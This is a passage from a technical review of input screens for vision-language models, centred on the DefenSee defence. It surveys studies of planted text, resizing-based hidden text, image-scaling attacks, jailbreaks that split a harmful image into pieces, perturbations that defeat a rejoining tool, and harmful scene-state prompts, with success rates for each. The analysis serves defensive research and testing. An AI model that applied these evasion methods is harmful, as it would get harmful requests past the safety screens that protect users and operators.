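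In video, a screen that samples its own selection of frames could also skip the one containing planted text. Across all the surgical tasks, planting text in only the first frame lowered accuracy from 65% to 44% on o4-mini-high and from 70% to 39% on Qwen2.5-VL. The team proposes checking frames for embedded text before the model processes them, but didn't test this.

### Distorted and stylised text

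Dedicated OCR engines have little knowledge of language to help them read unusual-looking letters. *When Vision Fails* (2023) presented altered text that OCR systems misread but people could still read. If a VLM reads such text as well as people do, a screen that relies on OCR can miss text that the model reads.

General VLMs may make the opposite mistake and replace an odd word with a more likely one. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests 15 models for this on documents with some altered words. It describes general VLMs as having strong language priors, OCR-specialised VLMs as having weaker ones, and traditional OCR engines as having essentially none.

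A screen can fail whether its text reader copies misspellings or corrects them. If an image contains the misspelt name of a dangerous substance, a traditional OCR engine would copy the misspelling, which a word list might miss. A VLM might restore the correct name, which would help, but it might also change a strange word into a harmless one while the target model reads it as something else. Keeping both transcripts would at least show where they differ.

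### When resizing removes text

Commercial services often shrink an image before the model receives it. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the effect with random five-character codes, printed in black on a white label ringed in red. For each model, they estimated the height of capital letters at which it reads half the codes exactly. The test included no attacks or OCR engines.

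| Model and setting | Copy it receives of a 4000 × 3000 photo | Readable height on a 4096 × 3072 image (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4000 × 3000 | 4 to 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1824 × 1368 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 wide (estimate) | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4000 × 3008 | 9.0 |

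Shrinking does erase text. When letters were less than half the readable size, no model read a single code correctly.

An operator can easily set up a screen that accidentally misses text the model can read. For example, the screen might shrink every photo to the size that Claude receives when the target model is GPT-6.1 Sol at its default setting. Letters 6 pixels high would shrink to about 3.3 pixels in the screen's copy, but the target model would get them at full size and may well read them. Two models can also differ when they receive the same pixels, since Qwen gets the whole photo and still needs larger letters than Sonnet.

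### When resizing reveals text

Shrinking an image can also let models read text that they miss at full size. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They showed the images to six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families and to ten people. The table shows the percentage of texts that each group read exactly.

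| Readers | Outlines, 512 × 512 | Shading, 512 × 512 | Outlines, 64 × 64 | Shading, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Models, lowest to highest | 80.3–99.7 | 0–1.0 | 0 | 93.7–100 |

When the image shrinks, the thin outlines disappear but the broad shading survives. People can read both texts at the larger size, but each model reads almost nothing except the outlines. Explaining the two layers in the prompt didn't help. Most models then returned a second text more often, but they had usually made it up.

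If the screen and the target model both receive the large image, they read the same text and the coverage condition roughly holds. But if the system shrinks the image after screening, the screen may approve one text while the target model reads the other. This test shrank the image by a factor of eight. Claude shrinks an 8000 × 6000 photo by a factor of about 3.6, and the study didn't test any sizes in between. It also didn't include an OCR engine or an attack.

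Optical illusions behave similarly. *SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on text and objects hidden in larger scenes. At full size, the models recognised 0% to 5.36% of them, even with hints. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised recognition to 91% to 100%. These tests also involved no OCR engine.

An image-scaling attack uses a file that looks harmless at full size but shows different content once software shrinks it. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) relates hidden text of the kind described above to these attacks, which Quiring and colleagues studied in 2020. Even careful inspection of the original file doesn't protect against them, because the harmful content isn't legible there.

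That paper also describes a way to train models to read such text directly from the original image. If developers adopt it, an upgraded target model could read hidden text that a previously effective screen misses.

*Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), one of the few studies to test actual moderation tools on hidden content, used AI-generated illusions containing hate speech or hate symbols. The best moderation classifier was only 20.9% to 24.5% accurate, depending on the kind of message, and the best VLM was 9.0% to 10.2% accurate. A target model that can't recognise the message is unlikely to follow it, so the main danger here is to people who see the picture.

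### Text that the user doesn't notice

The screen may still catch some text that the user misses. In their smart-glasses tests, Li, Wang and colleagues included planted text in Chinese and German, which a user may not understand, and text in fluorescent ink, which appears only under ultraviolet light. They report that VLMs remain vulnerable to both. Their results for the 12 models don't separate these variants from ordinary English print, with or without their blurring defence, TaCo-Guard, so the size of the effect is unknown.

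Once fluorescent ink glows, the camera records it like other visible text, so an OCR engine should be about as likely to read it as the target model is. A screen is more likely to miss foreign text that the model can read. An OCR engine set up for English may return nonsense for a line of Chinese, and an English word list won't match German, but most large VLMs read all three languages.

In the same tests, increasing the distance from one metre to two and a half lowered the attack success rate from 67% to 29% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero on GPT-4o. Distant text is also small in the photograph that the screen receives, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap between what the model reads and what the screen detects shrinks or grows with distance.

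### Screening the copy that the model receives

The most direct way to catch cues that appear when an image is resized is to shrink the image first, screen the smaller copy and send that same copy to the model.

This is practical with Claude, because its documentation gives the size limits and an operator can ask the service to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. A rejection would show that the operator's copy was still too large. Users lose little detail, since the service would have shrunk the image anyway. With GPT-6.1 Sol at its default setting, it's better to screen the full-size original, because shrinking it would remove detail the model could have used.

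Gemini is harder to match because Google doesn't publish how many pixels each image token covers. Vohra and Xu estimate that the default setting keeps a long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels, but warn that their estimates may be too high.

The screen's text reader may also resize the image internally. If that reader is another company's VLM, it has its own limits, which the operator has to check too.

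When an agent zooms in on a photo, the screen has more images to check. Vohra and Xu found that splitting photos into as many as nine tiles raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy on questions about small details by 11 to 14.5 percentage points, and they advise agents when to do this. But text that was too small to read in the original photo may become clear in a tile or crop. A screen that inspected only the original would miss that text, so the screen needs to check every tile or crop that the agent sends to the model.

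### Reading at several scales and contrasts

A screen can also read several versions of each image and combine the transcripts. In the two-layer test, Claude Sonnet 5 read 98.7% of the outlined texts at the large size and 100% of the shaded ones at the small size, so reading each image at both sizes would recover nearly all the texts. For tiny text, the screen can divide the image into overlapping tiles and enlarge them.

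Vohra and Xu also tested ways to zoom that need less processing, but these methods suit answering questions better than screening. In one, the model first identifies the region it needs and then receives a close-up. In the other, the system makes tiles only after Claude's response expresses uncertainty, and this scored within 1.4 points of always using tiles. Both rely on a user asking about a particular detail. Users won't ask about text they don't know is there, and a model that has overlooked it has no reason to express uncertainty.

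Contrast enhancement should help with faint text. If the background has a brightness of 10 and the letters 20, stretching the range from 0–30 to 0–255 increases the difference from 10 to 85. Stretching also amplifies noise, and none of these studies tested contrast enhancement as a defence.

Every extra version adds a chance of a false alarm. If each version independently triggers a false alarm on 2% of harmless images, five versions together would flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of those images. In practice the errors would overlap more, so the total would be lower.

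DefenSee also has a problem when it reads more than the target model can, because it copies the extracted text into the target model's prompt. If it recovers a planted instruction that was too faint for the target model to read, the target model then receives that instruction as readable text. A separate judge should check the extracted text first, and the target model should receive it only if it needs it.

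### Using the target model as the reader

If the target model transcribes the image for the screen, the screen has the same reading ability as the model, and it works from the same pixels as long as both calls use the same file and settings. An operator who rents the model can do this, but it requires an extra call per image.

A model that screens an image by reading its text can be misled by the same text as the model it protects. Clusmann and colleagues tried something similar by having a second copy of each model search the image for malicious content and review the first answer. This gave no significant protection on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, although the reviewer had the same image. However, adding a reminder about medical ethics reduced successful injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

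A model may also be influenced by text that it can't transcribe, so an empty or wrong transcript from the target model doesn't rule out an effect. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) found that LLaVA couldn't reproduce the words in typographic images, but its internal vectors still captured some of their general meaning. In the two-layer test, models sometimes got a few letters of the shaded text right and guessed the rest.

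Screening images with both the target model and a dedicated OCR engine looks better than using either alone. The engine can't follow instructions in the text it reads, and the model may read text that the engine misses. Text would stay hidden only if both missed it, though they may well fail on the same difficult images.

An operator can measure the remaining gap without using any attacks. Vohra and Xu released their test images and every model's answer. Running the screen's text reader on those images would show which codes a given model read and the screen missed. The codes are clearly marked and plainly printed, so faint or layered text would need a separate test.

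### Pixel perturbations

A better text reader does not help detect pixel perturbations, and a description of the image will probably omit them too. Wang and colleagues leave these attacks to future work.

DefenSee might still stop some of these perturbations by accident. The paper doesn't make clear whether the target model receives only the descriptions. If it does, a perturbation computed for that model never reaches it and could work only by distorting GPT-4o's description.

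Other defences, like the token masking described earlier, alter the image or the model. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports that attack success rates after defences such as compression and smoothing varied widely between defences and between models.

*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a defence that changes how a model processes words such as "the" and "of". The researchers tested it on BLIP, which can match images with captions. Without a defence, one attack put the attacker's chosen caption first 80.5% of the time. The new defence reduced this to between 12% and 16% and lowered the model's score on clean images by less than one point. Two older defences, TeCoA and FARE, reduced it to 19.3% and 12.9% but lowered the clean-image score by 16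 to 18 points. The older defences did better against a different attack, which succeeded 14.8% of the time against TeCoA and 9.7% against FARE, compared with 22% to 25% against the new defence. All three defences require changes inside the model.

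## Harm that no single region shows

A screen can read every word in an image and recognise every object, yet still miss a danger that lies in how the parts combine. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give the example of someone who photographs a dish and asks how to serve it. The question is harmless if the food is fresh and unsafe if it has spoiled, but asking for a description of the spoiled food is harmless. A screen might wrongly refuse to give that description if it checked only the photograph, and would miss the danger of serving the food if it checked only the question.

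Harm can also be spread across several images. Rashid and Dasu (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, express this as an inequality, where H scores the harmfulness of an input from 0 to 1 and κ is the score above which a model reliably refuses:

max H(xᵢ) < κ ≤ H(x₁, …, xₖ)

Each part xᵢ scores below the threshold, but the parts together reach it. If each part scores 0.2 and the whole scores 0.8, a screen that scores the parts separately can catch the attack only with a threshold of 0.2 or lower, and many harmless pictures probably score that high.

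### Harmful images divided into pieces

Many VLMs accept several images in one request. Rashid and Dasu split harmful images into pieces and compared the results with those for the whole images. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the most effective of their five ways of splitting the images, which was the same for every model. JailbreakV is a set of generated images, most with a harmful caption. The other set consists of photographs of prohibited objects.

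| Model | JailbreakV, whole | JailbreakV, divided | Objects, whole | Objects, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8 | 41.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 45.6 | 14.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15.5 | 50.5 | 13.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8 | 62.9 | 15.3 | 70.6 |

The vision encoders that Rashid and Dasu examined process each image separately, so the language model is the first component that can combine the pieces. They argue that developers train models to combine images for ordinary tasks but do most safety training on whole images.

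They tested this explanation on Llama 4 Scout with 500 harmful images, keeping the layout of the pieces constant and varying how widely the harmful content was spread. The estimated probability of a refusal was about 83% when one piece contained all the harm and about 44% when it was spread across all of them. Yet the model could still work out what the pieces showed together in more than 90% of cases, so it understood the content but often failed to refuse. (The estimate compares how likely the model is to produce a fixed refusal and a fixed compliant answer, so it isn't a count of actual refusals.)

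The attack works only if the model can put the pieces together. When the pieces were in the wrong order, the success rate fell almost to zero. This suggests that models could become more vulnerable as they get better at combining images, unless their safety training improves too.

### Rejoining the pieces

One remedy is to rejoin the pieces before the model answers. Rashid and Dasu first tried a tool that checks whether colours and patterns continue across the edges of two images, and joins them only if they match. On JailbreakV, it reduced the attack success rate from 62.9% to 15.0% on Llama 4 Scout and from 50.5% to 14.5% on Qwen3-VL, close to the rates for whole images. The tool failed to recognise 3.75% of the divided images.

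An attacker can get past this tool by taking harmless-looking images whose edges don't match and perturbing their pixels so that the model treats them like the harmful pieces. With the tool running, this attack succeeded in 60.5% of cases on Llama 4 Scout when the attacker had access to the model's internals, and in 55.7% when the attacker computed the perturbations on a different model.

Rashid and Dasu therefore also tried joining all the images in a request, whether or not they matched, and screening the result with Llama Guard 3 Vision, a moderation model from Meta. The table compares this with extra safety training. All figures are percentages for Llama 4 Scout. The attack success figures come from JailbreakV, and the last two columns come from 1,000 harmless questions about several images.

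| Defence | Success, plain pieces | Success, perturbed images | Accuracy on harmless questions | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 55.7 | 79.7 | 0.84 |
| Join everything, then screen | 17.2 | 6.4 | 33.1 | 8.8 |
| Extra safety training | 44.5 | 45.0 | 76.8 | 1.4 |

Joining all the images works well against both attacks, because the perturbations stop working when the layout changes. But it more than halves accuracy on ordinary questions. The model can no longer reliably identify which image contains an object, what differs between two images, or what order the images belong in.

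The moderation model may have contributed little against the plain pieces. The 17.2% success rate is about the same as the 17.8% for whole images with no defence, so rejoining alone could explain the improvement.

An operator could instead screen a joined copy and send the original images to the target model. This should preserve accuracy, but the perturbed images would probably get through, since the screen classifies them as harmless and they would reach the target model unchanged. Protection against plain pieces would depend entirely on how well the moderation model recognises the joined picture, which Rashid and Dasu don't report separately.

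The extra safety training reused 1,000 labelled examples and showed the model each image both whole and divided. It hardly affected ordinary use, but most of the attacks still worked. The team estimates that commercial safety training uses 10,000 to 80,000 examples, so training on more examples might work better.

Rejoining also reveals only harm that is visible once the pieces are side by side. Two photographs that were never parts of one image, such as one of a building and one of a guard's timetable, have no edges to match. They can still be placed in one frame, but the screen must then infer why someone might want both.

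### Scenes that imply a harmful request

Harm can depend on a combination of elements even within a single undivided image. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study scene states, their term for the people and objects in a picture, how they relate to each other, and how far an activity has progressed. The user types a question about the situation without stating a harmful aim, and the model infers from the picture what help the user wants.

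A picture might show a man, a ladder and an open upstairs window. The man could be a window cleaner, a homeowner who has lost his keys, or a burglar. None of the three regions is suspicious on its own, so any evidence of a burglary has to come from how they are arranged and what the man seems to be doing.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues paired 75 such scenes with questions and tested each scene in five visual styles on eight VLMs. On average, the models gave harmful help in 59.4% of cases. The rate was 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and a high of 72.3% for GLM-4.1V-9B. The style of the scene, such as photograph, pencil sketch or pixel art, made little difference, with averages between 57.0% and 61.7%.

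They then built an automated attack that turns harmful requests from seven categories of MM-SafetyBench into scenes. Across eight models, it succeeded in 71.2% of cases on average, compared with 19.0% for the benchmark's own kind of image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 87.3% and 4.4%. Current models therefore resist the images in DefenSee's published tests much more easily than these scenes.

GPT-4o-mini rated each answer, and an attack succeeded if harmfulness was at least 3 out of 10 and both relevance to the harmful aim and detail were at least 3 out of 5. This rule is fairly lenient, so some of the successes may have been only mildly harmful. Three people who rated 50 of the answers by the same rule counted 80% as successes, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 72%, so the model didn't overcount successes under that rule.

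In four of the categories, including the images raised the questions' success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 6.84% to 94.81%.

### Filtering the text or the image alone

That dependence on the picture makes it hard for a text filter to detect the attack. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested several filters on the questions sent to Qwen3-VL-8B. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor a set of rules from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit flagged any of them, so the attack's success rate stayed at 87.25%.

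Two other filters checked for improbable wording, measured by how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the text. They flagged 96 and 95 requests, about 11% of the total, and each reduced the success rate to 81.00%. Improbable wording is at best an indirect clue, and an attacker could probably avoid it by phrasing questions more naturally.

The team also tested ShieldGemma 2-4B, an image-moderation classifier based on Google's Gemma 3. It takes the whole image and estimates the probability that the image violates each of three built-in policies, which cover dangerous content, sexually explicit content, and violence or gore. The team blocked an image if any of the three probabilities was at least 0.5.

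This blocked 21.81% of the images overall. The rate was highest for malware, at 48.34%, and lowest for economic harm, at 13.65%. It was 18.02% for privacy violation and between 20.63% and 25.06% for the other four categories.

This is partly because the policies don't cover all the topics. A picture of someone reading another person's letters may involve a privacy violation, but it isn't sexual, violent or obviously dangerous. But the classifier also missed at least three quarters of the physical harm scenes, a topic close to two of its policies. The bigger problem is probably that the classifier judges what a picture shows, while the harm comes from the help the question asks for.

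The team doesn't report how many attacks would have succeeded after image moderation. The share of requests stopped could be higher than the share of images blocked, because some requests used more than one scene. If a request needed two scenes and the classifier had an independent 21.81% chance of blocking each one, it would stop about 39% of such requests (1 − 0.7819²).

Unlike DefenSee's region analysis, an image-moderation classifier judges the whole scene, so it keeps the background and doesn't split up objects that belong together. It also applies explicit policies, whereas a mask or heatmap only selects part of the image. But its verdict doesn't show where the problem is, so the screen can't use it to choose what to cover. The classifier also usually doesn't receive the prompt, so it gives the same verdict whether a user asks to describe the spoiled food or to serve it.

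Moderation models also vary greatly in how well they recognise harmful images. *SingGuard* (2026) tested several on images alone, and Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.0025 on weapons and 0.1875 on violence. Rashid and Dasu used this model to screen rejoined images, so its low scores are another reason to doubt that it contributed much. It might do better when also given a prompt, because a picture of a weapon isn't necessarily a harmful request.

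### Guard models that judge image and prompt together

A joint guard model receives the picture and the prompt together. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the guard takes the user's query, a list of risk categories and, if available, the target model's answer. The guard returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, with a category for anything unsafe. *OmniGuard* (2025) extends this to audio and video and explains its verdict in words. It also takes the safety policy as text, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the guard.

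Some guards target harm that arises from a combination. ShieldVLM was trained on 4,200 samples to detect such harm, according to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), which studies attacks that make guards flag harmless inputs. Newer guards that take both text and images include NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety and Shieldstral-1.0-3B, which *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) used for comparison.

A guard model with a high score may not work well as an input screen. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 93.10% for its own guard and 64.86% for OpenAI's moderation service. But the guards also received the target model's reasoning and answer, where the harm may already be written out.

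More direct evidence comes from SHIELD, which uses a model such as GPT-5-mini to classify the image and prompt together. Ren and colleagues tested it on 100 samples from SIUO, a dataset in which the harm comes from the image and text in combination. The table gives percentages without and with SHIELD. Refusals are what remains after subtracting harmful answers and non-answers.

| Target model | Harmful answers | Non-answers | Refusals |
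|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87 → 75 | 6 → 2 | 7 → 23 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 86 → 59 | 4 → 4 | 10 → 37 |
| Qwen2 | 61 → 72 | 24 → 5 | 15 → 23 |
| Qwen2.5 | 78 → 72 | 11 → 7 | 11 → 21 |
| Llama 3.2 | 6 → 12 | 81 → 70 | 13 → 18 |

Refusals rose on all five models, so SHIELD seems to detect some of the combined harm. But four still gave harmful answers more than half the time, and on Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 harmful answers became more common as non-answers fell. The team doesn't report how often the classifier detected the harm, so we can't tell whether it missed most cases or the target models gave harmful answers despite its warnings.

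A guard can also score well on a benchmark meant to require both image and prompt without combining the two. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues examined five such public benchmarks and found that the image revealed much of the answer in all of them. On two, VSCBench and MSSBench, simple classifiers that never received the prompt ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 88% to 90% of the time. On another, MMSafeAware, basic colour statistics perfectly separated safe and unsafe cases.

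The team then made groups of four cases by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that receives only the image can't tell the two requests about the hazardous scene apart, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A classifier that receives only the text has the same limit.

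Classifiers using the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. Classifiers that used separate image and text vectors, joined end to end, still reached 93.0%. But classifiers trained on one benchmark often did little better than chance on another, so an operator should test a joint guard on new kinds of input before relying on it.

### Whether DefenSee could catch these cases

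There seems to be no published test of DefenSee on divided images or scene states. Wang and colleagues leave attacks spread over several turns of a conversation for future work. Their good results on MM-SafetyBench don't establish that DefenSee can recognize harmful combinations, because *VLSBench* (2024) found that models trained to refuse using only text data also did well on common image benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench.

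DefenSee's auditor prompt puts image descriptions and the user's request together, which is the right basis for judging their combination. The 93.0% result for separately encoded image and text suggests that separate processing can keep most of the information a screen needs. *MSTS* (2025) also found that one VLM, MiniCPM-2.6, was safer when given equivalent text instead of image–text prompts. But the researchers wrote that text to preserve the combined meaning, which an automatic description might lose.

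DefenSee's template has slots for only one image, so how well it screens divided images depends on how an operator adapts it. Screening each piece separately would repeat the mistake of judging the parts alone. Putting the text and descriptions from all the pieces into one prompt could work for a divided caption, since the target model might recognise the phrase. It would probably work less well for a divided object, which GPT-4o might describe as several meaningless shapes. Also describing a rejoined copy of the image would help with both.

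DefenSee's image variants are poorly suited to scene states. The cut-out might keep the man but remove the ladder and window, and the heatmap descriptions might list the man and the ladder separately. The target model would then have to piece together how they were arranged. A single description of the whole image would probably preserve more of that arrangement.

In the final step, which Wang and colleagues call a cross-modal consistency check, the target model has to judge what its answer would help someone do, because a scene state and its question are consistent with each other. The cautious wording of the auditor prompt could lead the model to refuse the window cleaner as well as the burglar. The similarity gate may also let such ordinary-looking inputs through unscreened, as it may with prompt injections.

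A good first test would be to run DefenSee on all four combinations in each group that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built and count how often it refuses only the unsafe one.
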